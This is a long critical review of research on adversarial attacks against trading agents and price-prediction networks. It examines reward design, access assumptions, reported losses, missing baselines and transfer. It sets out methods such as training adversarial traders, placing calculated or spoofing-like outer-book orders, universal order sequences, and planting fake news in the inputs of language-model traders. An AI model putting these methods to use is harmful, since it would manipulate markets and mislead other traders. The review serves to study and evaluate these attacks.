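In the first term, which concerns the adversary's own money, Balance is its cash, P and P̂ are the values of its portfolio at two times, and α is a constant that scales dollars to the size of the second term. In the second term, which concerns the victim, S and a are the state and the victim's action before the adversary's order, and Ŝ and â are the state and action afterwards. π(a|S) is the probability that the victim's network assigns to a. A softmax function computes it by turning the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The second term is therefore the change in the probability of whichever action the victim chose.

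Take an adversary with $10,000 in cash and no shares, and set α to 0.0001. It buys 10 shares at $100, which leaves it with $9,000 in cash and $1,000 in shares. The victim's network gave its chosen action a probability of 60% before the purchase and gives its new choice 45% afterwards, so the second term is 0.15. The total depends on which of P and P̂ is the later value:

| | First term | Second term | Reward |
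|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, with P as the value after trading | (9,000 + 1,000 − 0) × 0.0001 = 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Buy, with P̂ as the value after trading | (9,000 + 0 − 1,000) × 0.0001 = 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Do nothing, victim's output unchanged | 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

On the first reading, buying is better than doing nothing, because the shares are worth what the adversary paid for them and the victim's output has changed. On the second, doing nothing is better, because the formula subtracts the cost of the shares twice, once when the adversary pays for them and again when it receives them. An adversary trained this way would learn to avoid holding shares, whatever the victim did. The first reading makes more financial sense, but the notation suggests the second, since the hats on S and a mark values after the order and a hat on P should mean the same.

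Balance is also an odd quantity to reward, because the reward for a step would normally count the change in balance. Here the adversary receives α times its cash at every step, including the cash it started with. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, losing a dollar now lowers the total reward by as much as losing $100 would if the formula counted only changes. How strongly this discourages early trading depends on α, as does the tradeoff between saving money and disturbing the victim.

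The second term is supposed to capture the attack, and it has a more serious problem, since it takes no account of whether a change does the victim any harm. Suppose the victim's network assigns 60% to buying, 30% to holding and 10% to selling, so that it buys. Here are four things an order might do to it:

| Victim's new choice | Its probability | Second term | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
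| Buy | 95% | 0.35 | None |
| Buy | 60% | 0 | None |
| Hold | 45% | 0.15 | Changed |
| Sell | 60% | 0 | Reversed |

The largest reward goes to an order that leaves the decision unchanged, and a complete reversal earns nothing because the victim's probability of selling is now the same as its earlier probability of buying. Comparing the whole set of probabilities would fix this. For example, adding up the absolute changes for all three actions would give at least 1.0 for the reversal and 0.7 for the first row. Even then, the reward would not depend on whether the change saves the victim money or costs it money.

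Ataiefard and Hemmati write that the victim's loss counts towards the adversary's reward, but no such quantity appears in the formula. A direct version would be easy to write down, because the adversary already receives the victim's profit:

R = (adversary's profit) × λ − (victim's profit),

with λ setting how much the attacker cares about its own money. There is an argument for the indirect version, though. The victim's profit is noisy and may arrive long after the decision that caused it, whereas a change in its output follows immediately and gives the adversary something to learn from at every step. The formula might still produce harmful behaviour if most changes to a well-trained agent's output are changes for the worse. The experiment did find losses, but they can't show that this reward was a good way to cause them unless a second adversary trains on a different reward for comparison.

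An earlier attack rests on the same idea and spells out the reasoning. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a well-trained player takes close to the best action in each state, so that pushing it towards any very different action should hurt it. They added to the adversary's usual objective the term

‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖,

where a is the victim's action, o is its observation, and the hats mark what they would be if the adversary had acted differently. The first part rewards a change in the victim's action and the second penalises a change in what it observes, so the adversary looks for small disturbances with large effects. Wu and colleagues also gave the term more weight at moments when the victim's decision depended heavily on the adversary's behaviour. Their adversaries won 60% of robot contests on average, against 50% for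 the original method.

That reasoning is weaker in a market. Goldblum and colleagues' price predictors were already little better than guessing, so pushing one away from its first choice doesn't reliably make it worse. Wu and colleagues also kept the reward for winning, so a disturbance that didn't help beat the victim would earn the adversary little reward. Ataiefard and Hemmati's formula has no comparable safeguard, because the adversary's own money is a poor measure of what the victim loses.

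Some changes also matter more than others. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that first identifies critical states, in which a bad action has a disproportionate effect on the outcome, then concentrates on them. For a trading agent, a wrong decision just before a large price move costs far more than one in a quiet market, but the second term gives the same reward for both.

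### The access this requires

Ataiefard and Hemmati say the attack requires "no extra access" to the victim, only trading in the same market. The reward formula contradicts this because it uses π(a|S), the probability that the victim chooses action a in state S, which the victim's orders don't reveal. An agent with a 60% probability of buying and one with a 95% probability may send the same order to buy 100 shares.

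An outsider can rarely estimate the victim's action probabilities by counting its actions, because the same order book, with the same indicators and the same holdings, almost never comes up twice. If the victim chooses its actions at random according to those probabilities, estimating a probability of 60% to within about five percentage points would take about 100 observations of the same state. If the victim always takes the most probable action, counting would not reveal the probabilities even if states did repeat.

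In a real market, the difference between the victim's outputs before and after the adversary acts also reflects what other traders did between the victim's two readings of the order book, and how the victim's own last trade changed its holdings. To isolate the adversary's effect, the simulator has to hold the rest of the market still or run the same moment twice, with and without the adversary's action.

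Not knowing the victim's profit is a lesser obstacle, because anyone who can identify all of the victim's trades can use public prices to estimate what it gained or lost on them.

Other researchers would disagree on what to call this level of access. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) counts a view of the victim's action probabilities as white-box access. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reserves "strict black-box" for attackers who see only what the victims observe and do.

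| Study | What the attacker gets from the victim | The study's label |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* | Observations and actions | Strict black-box |
| Gleave and colleagues | Actions, in unlimited play | Black-box |
| Ataiefard and Hemmati | Actions, profit and the probability of each chosen action | Gray-box |
| Wang and colleagues | The network's output for any input | Gray-box |
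| Casper and colleagues | Action probabilities, predictions of future reward or internal activity | White-box |

Such access helped adversaries in a simulated football game, where Casper and colleagues compared an adversary that saw only the pitch with others that also received information from inside the victim's network. The adversary that received the victim's action probabilities and its prediction of future reward did significantly better than the pitch-only one. Those that received the network's internal activity did as well after 5 million steps as the pitch-only adversary did after 50 million. These adversaries used the information to choose their moves, while Ataiefard and Hemmati used it to calculate a reward, so the size of the advantage may differ in their attack.

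Ataiefard and Hemmati's claim of no extra access is closer to the truth for carrying out the attack than for preparing it. An adversary needs its reward only while it is learning, so the finished policy can trade without the victim's probabilities, provided it still gets the inputs it learned to use. Preparing the attack takes a working copy of the victim in a simulator, which the victim's owners are the most likely to have. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, since developers can use such methods to find flaws that outsiders would struggle to detect. An attacker could also get a copy if the victim were a commercial product or open-source software, which is how Wang and colleagues justify their own access to KataGo.

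An attacker without a copy of the victim can try to build one. To calculate their extra term without using the victim's network, Wu and colleagues recorded what the victim observed and how it acted, then trained one network to imitate its policy and another to predict its next observation. They used these two networks to estimate the hypothetical action â. With the same step, Ataiefard and Hemmati's victim would no longer need to reveal its probabilities, though the estimates would be wrong wherever the imitation is poor. The attacker would still need pairs of observations and actions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even the most restricted earlier attacks on teams of cooperating agents required such pairs, apart from those that merely add noise. For a trading agent, the public order book supplies most of the observation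 but not the agent's cash and holdings, and an attacker can record the agent's actions only by identifying which orders are the agent's.

The remaining option is to train the adversary against a different agent and hope that it also works against the target. This sometimes worked in Lim and Soh's experiment. One adversary cut the score of a robot it had not trained against by 6.05 points, on a task with a maximum score of 6, and some adversaries did more damage to such robots than the adversaries trained against those robots did. But the five robots shared the same task, network design and training procedure, and differed only in the random numbers used in training, whereas two firms' trading agents may share only the market they trade in.

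## What the attack did to three trading agents

In a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICMLA 2023, Ataiefard and Hemmati tested their adversary against three victims: a baseline deep reinforcement learning agent, an ensemble that combines several learned policies, and an industrial partner's automated trading software. Each victim traded in three ABIDES configurations.

Each episode covered a full American trading session, from 9:30 to 16:00, with a chance to place an order every 20 milliseconds, or 1.17 million steps in all. The test covered 50 episodes in each configuration, while the adversary had trained on only four days, equal to 8% of the test data. It counts in the attack's favour that so little training was enough for a much longer test. But days from the same configuration come from the same mix of simulated traders, so the test is weak evidence of how the attack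 would perform in an unfamiliar market.

The adversary and the victim started with equal budgets, so an attacker copying the experiment would need as much capital as its victim.

### The results

Ataiefard and Hemmati measured the following:

- Mean reward is the victim's average reward per step, where the reward is the change in the value of its portfolio.
- Policy output change is how far the output of the victim's network moves when the adversary trades.
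- The fall in cumulative returns compares what the victim earns over a whole episode with and without the adversary.
- The fall in per-step returns makes the same comparison one step at a time.
- The adversary's loss is the share of its own portfolio that it loses during the attack.
- The loss hit ratio is the share of the victim's losses that comes from trading directly with the adversary.

The main results for each victim, over the three markets, were these:

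| Victim | Fall in cumulative returns | Fall in per-step returns | Adversary's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.9% | 139.4% | 16.7% |
| Ensemble | 74.5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Industrial agent | 66.8% | 85.5% | 40.0% |

Mean reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711. The policy output changed by 16% to 47%, and the loss hit ratio was between 10% and 18%.

The victims did worse in all nine combinations. If the adversary's presence made no difference and the combinations were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 512 tries. They aren't fully independent, because the same victims appear in several markets. The direction of the effect is still fairly certain, but its size and cause are much less so.

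The industrial agent lost the smallest share of its returns and cost the adversary the most to attack. This may be because it had a better policy, or only because it traded less or used different features, but three agents are too few to tell.

The change in policy output is the least informative of these measures. The adversary's reward depended partly on changing the victim's output, so a large change mainly confirms that the training worked.

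### Why the headline percentages are unstable

The paper's headline results, falls of 139.4%, 93.7% and 85.5%, come from the per-step measure. It isn't clear from the headline whether the baseline agent still made money under attack, because the cumulative measure gives a fall of 87.9% instead of 139.4%. If the agent normally earns $100, a fall of 87.9% leaves it with $12.10, while a fall of 139.4% leaves it with a loss of $39.40.

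The trouble lies in dividing by very small numbers. Take a victim with three steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal return | $5.00 | $4.00 | $0.10 | $9.10 |
| Return under attack | $5.00 | $4.00 | −$0.40 | $8.60 |
| Fall | 0% | 0% | 500% | 5.5% |

The three per-step falls average 167%, although the victim has lost only 50 cents out of $9.10. The third step dominates the average because its normal return is close to zero.

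Returns over 20 milliseconds are nearly always close to zero. If the price does not move during a step, the return is exactly zero and the percentage reduction is undefined, so the experimenter has to drop the step or adjust the formula. A negative normal return reverses the sign of the result. If an attack turns a loss of 10 cents into a loss of 40 cents, the usual formula (the normal return minus the attacked return, divided by the normal return) gives −300%, which would count the larger loss as an improvement.

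The paper also describes the headline figures inconsistently, as the best values in the text and as averages in the table caption. If they are the best values, a typical attack had a smaller effect.

The cumulative measure is safer because returns over a whole day are usually further from zero than returns over a fiftieth of a second. It can still mislead when the victim normally makes little. If a victim would have earned $2 on $10,000 but instead loses $2, its return has fallen by 200%, though the $4 difference is negligible. Dollar losses, or losses as a share of starting capital, would make the damage much easier to judge if reported with their spread over the 50 episodes.

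Mean reward is hard to reconcile with either measure. If each reward is the change in portfolio value over one step, the rewards in an episode should add up to the episode's profit. The drop in mean reward from 0.623 to −0.711 would then mean that profit fell by 214%, leaving a loss larger than the original profit. But the largest reported fall in cumulative returns is 101.43%, which would leave a victim with a loss equal to 1.43% of its normal profit. If no victim did worse than that and all were normally profitable, mean reward could not have dropped below about −0.009.

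Both results can be right if the reward is scaled further or if the two measures come from different runs. Without knowing which, a reader can't convert the mean reward into money. The fall in cumulative returns is more usable, although it also needs a unit.

### Did the attacker spend less than its victim lost?

Ataiefard and Hemmati also report that the adversary used 427.77% less budget than the baseline agent. Taken literally this is impossible, since nothing can shrink by more than 100%. The number appears to be a ratio of two percentages from the table:

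87.9 / 16.7 − 1 ≈ 4.26, or 426%,

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. In words, the baseline agent's percentage loss was 427% larger than the adversary's. The same calculation gives about 188% for the ensemble and 67% for the industrial agent.

The two percentages can't be meaningfully compared because the paper defines them as shares of different things. The victim's 87.9% is a share of the returns it would otherwise have earned, while the adversary's 16.7% is a share of its portfolio, meaning its capital.

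Suppose the victim and the adversary each start with $100, and the victim normally makes a profit of $5. Under attack, the victim loses 87.9% of that profit, or $4.40, but still makes a small profit and finishes with $100.60. The adversary loses 16.7% of its capital, or $16.70, and finishes with $83.30. It therefore loses about $3.80 for every dollar it costs the victim.

With equal capital, the attacker loses less money than its victim only if the victim's normal profit is large enough. For the baseline agent, the break-even point is

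16.7% / 0.879 ≈ 19% of capital.

The profit is about 35% for the ensemble and 60% for the industrial agent. If these are results for a single day, they would be extraordinary in any real market. A simulated market may be easier to beat, but the victims' ordinary profits in dollars would settle the question.

The paper's wording leaves the units uncertain, but the percentages are probably shares of profit, because the maximum is 101.43%. A trader who has not borrowed can't lose more than all of its capital, but it can easily lose more than all of its profit. If "returns" instead meant the victim's final portfolio value, both percentages would be shares of capital. A victim starting with $100 would then lose about $88 while its attacker lost about $17, and the claim of a cheaper attack would still essentially hold.

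Although the adversary always lost a smaller percentage than its victim, it may well have lost more money. In the small order book used earlier, a round trip costs one cent on a $100 share, or 0.01%. An adversary that paid only this spread would need well over a thousand round trips with its entire capital to lose 16.7%, or roughly one every 14 seconds throughout the day. It could also have lost money faster by moving the price against itself or by holding shares as they fell. Any of these would involve orders large or frequent enough to affect other traders, including those that don't use neural networks.

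### Unfamiliar order books or ordinary price impact

Ataiefard and Hemmati took the low loss hit ratio as a sign that unfamiliar order books had led the victims to make bad decisions, but price impact could produce the same ratio. Suppose the victim holds 1,000 shares and the adversary sells enough to other traders to lower the price by two cents. The victim's portfolio loses $20 in value even though the victim hasn't traded with the adversary or anyone else, and its policy may have been working perfectly.

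Such effects can last in ABIDES even when no trader uses a learned policy. In a simulation by Balch and colleagues, the other traders followed simple rules, yet the price settled at a new level after a single market order for every share on offer within 1% of the best price. The researchers suggested that this happened because the order had thinned the book, because it had changed what the other traders held and therefore what they would pay for more, and because some of them accepted the new best price instead of waiting for their own. That order was extreme, and the effect in Ataiefard and Hemmati's markets would depend on which traders were in them. But a large trader who keeps buying or selling all day could plausibly do similar damage.

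The loss hit ratio also lacks a point of comparison. If the adversary was on the other side of 15% of all the victim's trades, 15% of the losses is about what you would expect by chance. If it was on the other side of only 2%, the same ratio would suggest it was picking out the victim's losing trades.

Another way to separate the two explanations, besides masking the victim, is to rerun the attacked market with the same adversary orders but have the victim repeat the trades it made without the attack. Its decisions are then unchanged, so any drop in profit comes from worse prices. Suppose the victim earns $50 normally, $20 when it repeats its normal trades in the attacked market, and $6 when it makes its own decisions there. Of the $44 loss, $30 comes from price impact and $14 from changed decisions, and only the $14 would support the idea that the adversary misled the victim.

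Shi and Cartlidge (2023) divided up price impact in a similar way in *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation*. They simulated a market without a large buyer, then with one that the background traders ignored, and finally with one they could react to. The difference between the first two runs is the direct effect of the buyer's orders, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the other traders' response. When the buyer accounted for only 1% of volume, the others did not respond noticeably.

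Even if changed decisions explain most of the loss, the order books may not have been unfamiliar, because a planted bid can mislead a policy by looking exactly like the honest bids in its training. Gleave and colleagues measured unfamiliarity for their robots. They recorded the activity inside a victim's network while it faced a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it, and used the model to estimate the likelihood of the network's activity against other opponents. The activity was least likely against the trained adversary, but only slightly more likely against the random opponent, which rarely won. Taking the same measurement on the trading agents, with order books from normal and attacked episodes, would directly test Ataiefard and Hemmati's inference.

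### Missing comparisons

Ataiefard and Hemmati compared a market containing a trained adversary with one containing no adversary. This shows what happens when a well-funded, active trader joins the market, but not how much the adversary's training contributed. They did not make four further comparisons that would help show this.

The most useful would be a trader that spends the same budget on random orders. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, included one in an earlier simulation with 40 investors and a market maker. The market maker followed a fixed rule and quoted more aggressively on whichever side of the book had more volume. The adversary placed small orders that it chose with the help of a model trained to predict the price, while the random trader placed orders of the same size by chance. Miot ran 5,000 simulations of each market:

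| Market maker's profit | No extra trader | Random trader | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 177,000 | 71% of normal | 67% of normal |
| Median | 54,000 | 95% of normal | 92% of normal |
| Lower quartile | 39,000 | 80% of normal | 72% of normal |

The adversary cut the market maker's mean profit by 33%, but a trader placing random orders cut it by 29%, so the calculated orders added four percentage points. Miot's adversary also lost money, about 50,000 on average. The investors benefited, with their average loss falling from 4,000 to 2,000.

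This result may not carry over to a neural network, and random interference does not always hurt. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted social media posts in the input of a trading system made of several language models. One attacker posted only bad news about Apple shares. Another had the same daily budget but chose between good and bad news at random. When planted posts made up 45% of what the system read, the bad-news attacker lowered the system's return over the month by 3.6 percentage points. The random posts also shifted the system's forecasts, but its return was 2.3 points higher than normal. The harm came from the direction of the posts, not their volume. The test was small, with one stock, one month and results averaged over five runs, but it shows why we can't guess what a random trader would have done to Ataiefard and Hemmati's victims.

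A comparison with an untrained adversary would help show how much training contributed to the harm. This adversary would have the same network and budget as the trained one, but with the random weights that network had before training. Unlike a random trader, it might favour buying, for example, and buy steadily until its money ran out, which would move the price a great deal. If it did nearly as much harm as the trained adversary, training would have added little beyond a willingness to trade.

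Outsiders would have to train the adversary against a stand-in, so the danger they pose depends mostly on whether the attack transfers to a victim it was not trained on. Ataiefard and Hemmati had three different victims in the same simulator, so they could have trained the adversary on one and tested it on the other two. If the damage had carried over from the baseline agent to the industrial one, the attack would look far more practical. Otherwise, the results would mainly concern people who already have a copy of the agent.

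The last missing comparison is with a victim that keeps learning during the attack. Such an agent might learn to cope with the adversary, as Gleave and colleagues' runner did, or it might learn bad habits from the distorted prices and keep them after the adversary leaves. An owner who retrains an agent every week needs to know which effect is larger, and tests on a frozen victim can't show that.

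### Replications and later work

Searches of arXiv and the web on December 6, 2026 found no replication of the experiment or direct follow-up, and did not find its replication package. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the industrial agent because its software is private. This problem is common in the field. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists proprietary data and deployment settings as a limit on reproducibility. But the simulator is open-source, so other researchers could run the same kind of attack on their own agents and include the comparisons that the original lacks.

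Later studies have addressed other questions instead of repeating the test. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* trained an agent that found profitable round trips without being told how its orders would affect the price. The agent exploited the market's response rather than a particular trained trading agent, so its success neither confirms nor contradicts the 2023 results. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026), the adversary disturbs macroeconomic conditions, which no trader could do by placing orders.

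*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) also lets its adversary control the market itself, including how the price drifts and how often orders arrive. The researchers trained agents both in markets whose settings a learned adversary chose and in markets whose settings were drawn at random, a comparison that Ataiefard and Hemmati's design lacks. They also tested an earlier form of the adversary, and the settings it controls have the same permitted ranges in both kinds of market, so an experimenter can compare deliberate interference with random variation of the same possible size.

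## Designing misleading orders on substitute models

An adversary that learns by trial and error has to interact with its victim, or a copy of it, millions of times. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model on the same task, calculate which orders would mislead the substitute, and place those orders in the hope that they also mislead the victim.

If the victim is a price predictor, the attacker can build the substitute without any information from the victim, because anyone can obtain past order books and train a network to predict the next price move. If the victim's owner trained it in much the same way, the two networks may share weaknesses. Miot's adversary relied on such a substitute. It learned from an anonymous order book, without data on the market maker's strategy, and predicted whether the price would rise or fall in the next round with a precision of around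 70%.

In 2021, Goldblum and colleagues tried the approach on real order books. They attacked price predictors, which are one part of a trading system, rather than complete trading agents.

### From a gradient to a list of orders

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. Calculating it requires the model's weights, which the attacker has for the substitute but not for the victim.

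Goldblum and colleagues' models took in 60 seconds of Nasdaq data at 100 snapshots a second. Each snapshot was reduced to the size-weighted average price, which gave 6,000 numbers. From these, the models predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. The researchers set the thresholds so that "roughly level" covered a third of the training data. They used one month of 2019 data for each of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, keeping only the first hour of each day, and trained on the first 16 trading days and tested on the last four. For each stock they trained three models:

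- a linear model, which adds up the 6,000 numbers with a weight on each;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a network with four fully connected layers of 8,000 units;
- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the numbers in order and carries a memory forward.

The attacker could add whole shares at any of the ten best bid and ten best ask prices. One extra share at price p moves the size-weighted average (SWA) by about

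(p − SWA) / S,

where S is the total number of shares listed. Suppose prices are one cent apart and the average lies midway between the best bid and the best ask. A share at the best bid is then half a cent from the average, while one at the tenth-best bid is nine and a half cents away and moves the average 19 times as far, for almost the same capital. This helps explain why the researchers found calculated orders concentrated at the outer edges of the book, much as in spoofing. Outer orders are also less likely to trade.

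A placed order stays in the book, so the researchers carried each one forward into later snapshots until a trade took place at its price, then treated it as filled and removed it. An order placed in the first second could therefore affect nearly all 6,000 inputs, while one placed in the last second could affect no more than 100. They wrote this simulation so that gradients could pass from the prediction back to each order.

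### The white-box test

In the first test, the attacker had the victim's own weights. Starting from no orders, the program repeatedly increased whichever orders would most raise the model's error. It stopped when the prediction became wrong or the orders required more than $100,000 of capital, after at most 200 rounds. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Stock and type of order | Linear | MLP | LSTM |
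|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, random | −0.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Ford, calculated | −18.0 | −29.3 | −14.6 |
| General Electric, random | −1.4 | −3.2 | −2.6 |
| General Electric, calculated | −16.9 | −27.0 | −15.1 |
| Nvidia, random | +3.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Nvidia, calculated | −5.2 | −8.1 | −1.6 |

The attacks lowered the MLP's accuracy on Ford shares from 36.6% to 7.2%. Successful attacks needed about $24,000 of capital on average and added only 0.4% to the shares in the order book. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

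This comparison makes the calculated orders look more effective than they were, though. The program was given the right answers and attacked only correct predictions, so it could only lower accuracy, whereas random orders can also turn a wrong prediction into a right one. The MLP was also only about three points more accurate than guessing to begin with. The random orders may therefore have left most predictions unchanged or scrambled nearly all of them, and telling which happened would require counting the changed predictions rather than measuring accuracy.

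The program attacked only correct predictions, so its success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. On Ford stock, it reversed about 80% of the MLP's correct predictions, 52% of the linear model's and 40% of the LSTM's. Goldblum and colleagues suspected that the LSTM was no more robust than the others, and that the attack did worse on it because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients give the attacker little useful guidance.

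The attack largely failed on Nvidia. Its shares cost about $180 at the time, against $9 for Ford, so $100,000 would cover about 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia also had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The researchers explain that each share therefore changed the average by a large step, and rounding the calculated orders to whole shares made them ineffective. They infer that predictors for such stocks are more robust in general, but the rounding may have defeated only this method of attack. A program that searched directly among whole-share orders might do better.

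### One sequence of orders for any minute

Nobody could carry out the white-box attack in a real market. As Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker would have to know which way the price was about to move, see the whole minute before placing the first order, and have the victim's weights.

Their second attack removes all three requirements. It uses a universal perturbation, a single sequence of orders calculated in advance to work on many different inputs. The sequence specifies each order by its time within the minute and its distance from the best price, so the attacker can use it whatever the current price is. To find the sequence, the program minimises

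Σ L(f(x + δ), y) + γT

over many past minutes. Here f is the substitute, x is the original data, δ is the effect of the orders on it, and y is the prediction the attacker wants. L is the substitute's error measured against y, so a low value means that it makes the desired prediction. T is the size of the orders relative to the book, and γ sets how heavily to penalise it.

The researchers then ran the sequences on later Ford data. They counted an input as fooled if the model would have classified it correctly, the correct answer was not y, and the orders changed the prediction to y:

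| Orders designed on | Linear model fooled | MLP fooled | LSTM fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| MLP | 11.9% | 36.1% | 40.5% |

These orders added about 1% to the shares in the book. In one example, a sequence designed without the penalty fooled the victim on 157 of the 341 inputs it otherwise classified correctly, and added 3.8% to the book. A sequence designed with the penalty fooled it on 123 inputs and added 0.9%.

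Orders designed on the MLP fooled the LSTM 40% of the time, the MLP itself 36% and the linear model 12%. If each rate rests on about 341 inputs, its standard error is roughly 2.6 percentage points, so the difference between the LSTM and the MLP could be chance, but the difference between the LSTM and the linear model is too large for that. An attacker who designed orders on an MLP would do reasonably well against an LSTM but mostly fail against a linear model. The LSTM's high rate also supports the suspicion that gradient masking made it look strong in the white-box test.

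The 40% counts only minutes when the LSTM's original prediction was correct and was not already y. The LSTM was right about 36% of the time, and roughly a third of those predictions would already have been y. That left about a quarter of all minutes, so fooled predictions made up about 10% of the total. An attacker who wants to trade ahead of the victim needs to know how often it predicts y overall, including when it would otherwise have been wrong. Goldblum and colleagues did not report that for this test, nor how often random orders would have produced y.

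The sequence designed to make a model predict a fall consisted of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Sell orders raise the size-weighted average by adding weight above it, so the average dips with the buy orders and then recovers. The researchers describe this once as faking downward momentum and elsewhere as exploiting the model's tendency to predict that prices will return to normal. The second explanation fits better, since the model predicts a fall after the last orders push the average up.

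That prediction could even come true, because the average drops back if the attacker cancels the last sell orders. The victim's mistake would be to treat the average as a forecast of the price at which it could trade.

Timing is another obstacle. The sequence is designed to start at the beginning of the victim's 60-second window, but a live system may make a new prediction every second or every hundredth of a second. The orders would then fall at a different point in each window, and the attacker would need to know which prediction mattered.

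Nehemya and colleagues objected that the method suits only stocks with low trading volume, because the order book may change completely before the attacker's orders reach it. The universal sequence partly avoids this problem because it needs no calculation at the time of the attack and follows the best price, but fast trading could still fill or displace the orders. Nvidia's results suggest that for thinly traded stocks, the book changes more slowly but whole-share orders are too coarse.

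### Which attacks need the data feed

Several studies from the same period altered the victim's data without trading. Nehemya and colleagues calculated a universal disturbance from 120 samples taken on three days in January 2018, then added it to the prices of large American stocks over the following six weeks. Their three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes, with 66% to 68% accuracy. The disturbance was about 0.02% of the share price, or under four cents on a $141 share. On average, it made the networks predict a rise more than 92% of the time. The normal rate was probably around 50%, since half the test samples were rises. Random disturbances of the same size changed that rate by no more than two points.

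The effect was weakest in the week of February 2 to 8, when the market fell sharply. A disturbance calculated in calm conditions was less able to make the networks predict a rise when the market was falling, and a universal sequence of orders could well have the same weakness.

Disturbances designed on one network transferred well to the others, making them predict a rise 93% to 95% of the time for IBM and Apple. The researchers think this is probably because all three networks had the same training data and received the same 17 features from the same code. Two competing firms would rarely have so much in common unless both had built on the same open-source program.

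A trader could afford to move the price by 0.02% with orders. In the earlier example of the square-root rule, $5 million of purchases raised a stock's price by 0.1%. A fifth of that rise takes one twenty-fifth of the purchases, or about $200,000. But the trader couldn't reproduce the disturbance precisely while others were trading, because it is a fixed pattern across 25 one-minute records, added to whatever prices would have occurred anyway. Moving the real price would also affect later prices, so the victim's prediction of a rise might be correct.

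Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, attacked two reinforcement learning agents. Both were deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each possible action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The attacker knew the victim's weights and changed only the latest entry in its input. On a basic agent that could hold at most one share, the simpler of two gradient methods changed the action in 66% of 31,779 attempts. On an agent built with TensorTrade, an open-source framework used for actual trading, the same method succeeded in only 6 of 242 attempts. The second test was stricter because the agent had 181 possible actions and a change counted only if it switched between buying, selling and waiting.

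The TensorTrade agent's latest entry held three numbers: the latest return, the MACD and the RSI. All three are calculated from the same closing prices, so once the earlier prices are fixed, a single new price determines them all. Faghan and colleagues changed each number separately, which can give combinations that no price could produce. To do this, an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the victim's software had calculated them. They also tested delaying the data by one step, which again requires access to the feed.

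Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Management Strategy*, trained a second agent to decide when to alter the market data that a portfolio agent received, and by how much. The attack still changed the data directly instead of placing orders in the market.

| Attack | What the attacker must change | Possible with orders alone? |
|---|---|---|
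| Goldblum and colleagues, white-box | The public order book | No, because it needs future data |
| Goldblum and colleagues, universal | The public order book | Yes, in principle |
| Miot | The public order book | Yes, in a simulated market |
| Nehemya and colleagues | Prices on their way to the victim | No |
| Faghan and colleagues | The victim's processed input, or its timing | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Market data on its way to the victim | No |

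### From a fooled prediction to a losing trade

Goldblum and colleagues did not connect their predictors to a program that trades, so they did not measure trading losses. A trading program may not act on a forecast because the forecast is weak, a risk limit prevents the trade, or the program already owns the shares. *Deep limit order book forecasting* (2025) reports that high forecasting power does not necessarily produce signals a trader can act on. Goldblum and colleagues' models were barely better than chance even before the attack, so trading on those original predictions might have lost money too.

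Miot's simulation measured losses in a market where other traders reacted, but turning the gradient into orders required a crude simplification. Where the gradient indicated more shares on the bid side, the adversary placed a one-lot bid at that depth. Where it indicated fewer, the adversary placed a one-lot sell order instead, because a trader can't remove other people's orders. The adversary ignored the part of the gradient that concerned prices. This step may have lost much of the calculated pattern, which could be one reason the adversary did only slightly more harm than a random trader.

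Research on language-model traders suggests that manipulated inputs can reach an agent's decision without changing its trade. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a system called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and refined it using the target agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

### Later work on transfer

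More recent attacks on price models have mostly altered data, and neither of the two described here uses orders. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025), in *The Ephemeral Threat*, went further than the early studies by following small changes in input prices through a complete trading system, and found that they led to worse trades and financial results. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, used a network's own gradients to double the slope of its stock forecasts, and proposed delivering the attack through malware in the prediction software.

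Substitutes may resemble their targets because order books have a similar structure across stocks. In *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book* (2025), a network trained on one Shenzhen stock predicted four others with an average accuracy of about 70%. But two models can learn the same useful patterns and still make different mistakes. *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, recommends training the substitute on the victim's own training data and, ideally, giving it a similar design. An outsider can buy the same market history but would have to guess the victim's features, time horizon and network.

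Attacks can also transfer much less effectively than in Nehemya and colleagues' experiment. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested general forecasting models, not trading models. On one dataset, three standard attacks designed on a substitute raised the other models' average squared error by only 4% to 6%, though the paper's own method did better. For financial models, Zeng and colleagues still listed generalisation from one model to another as an open question in May 2026.

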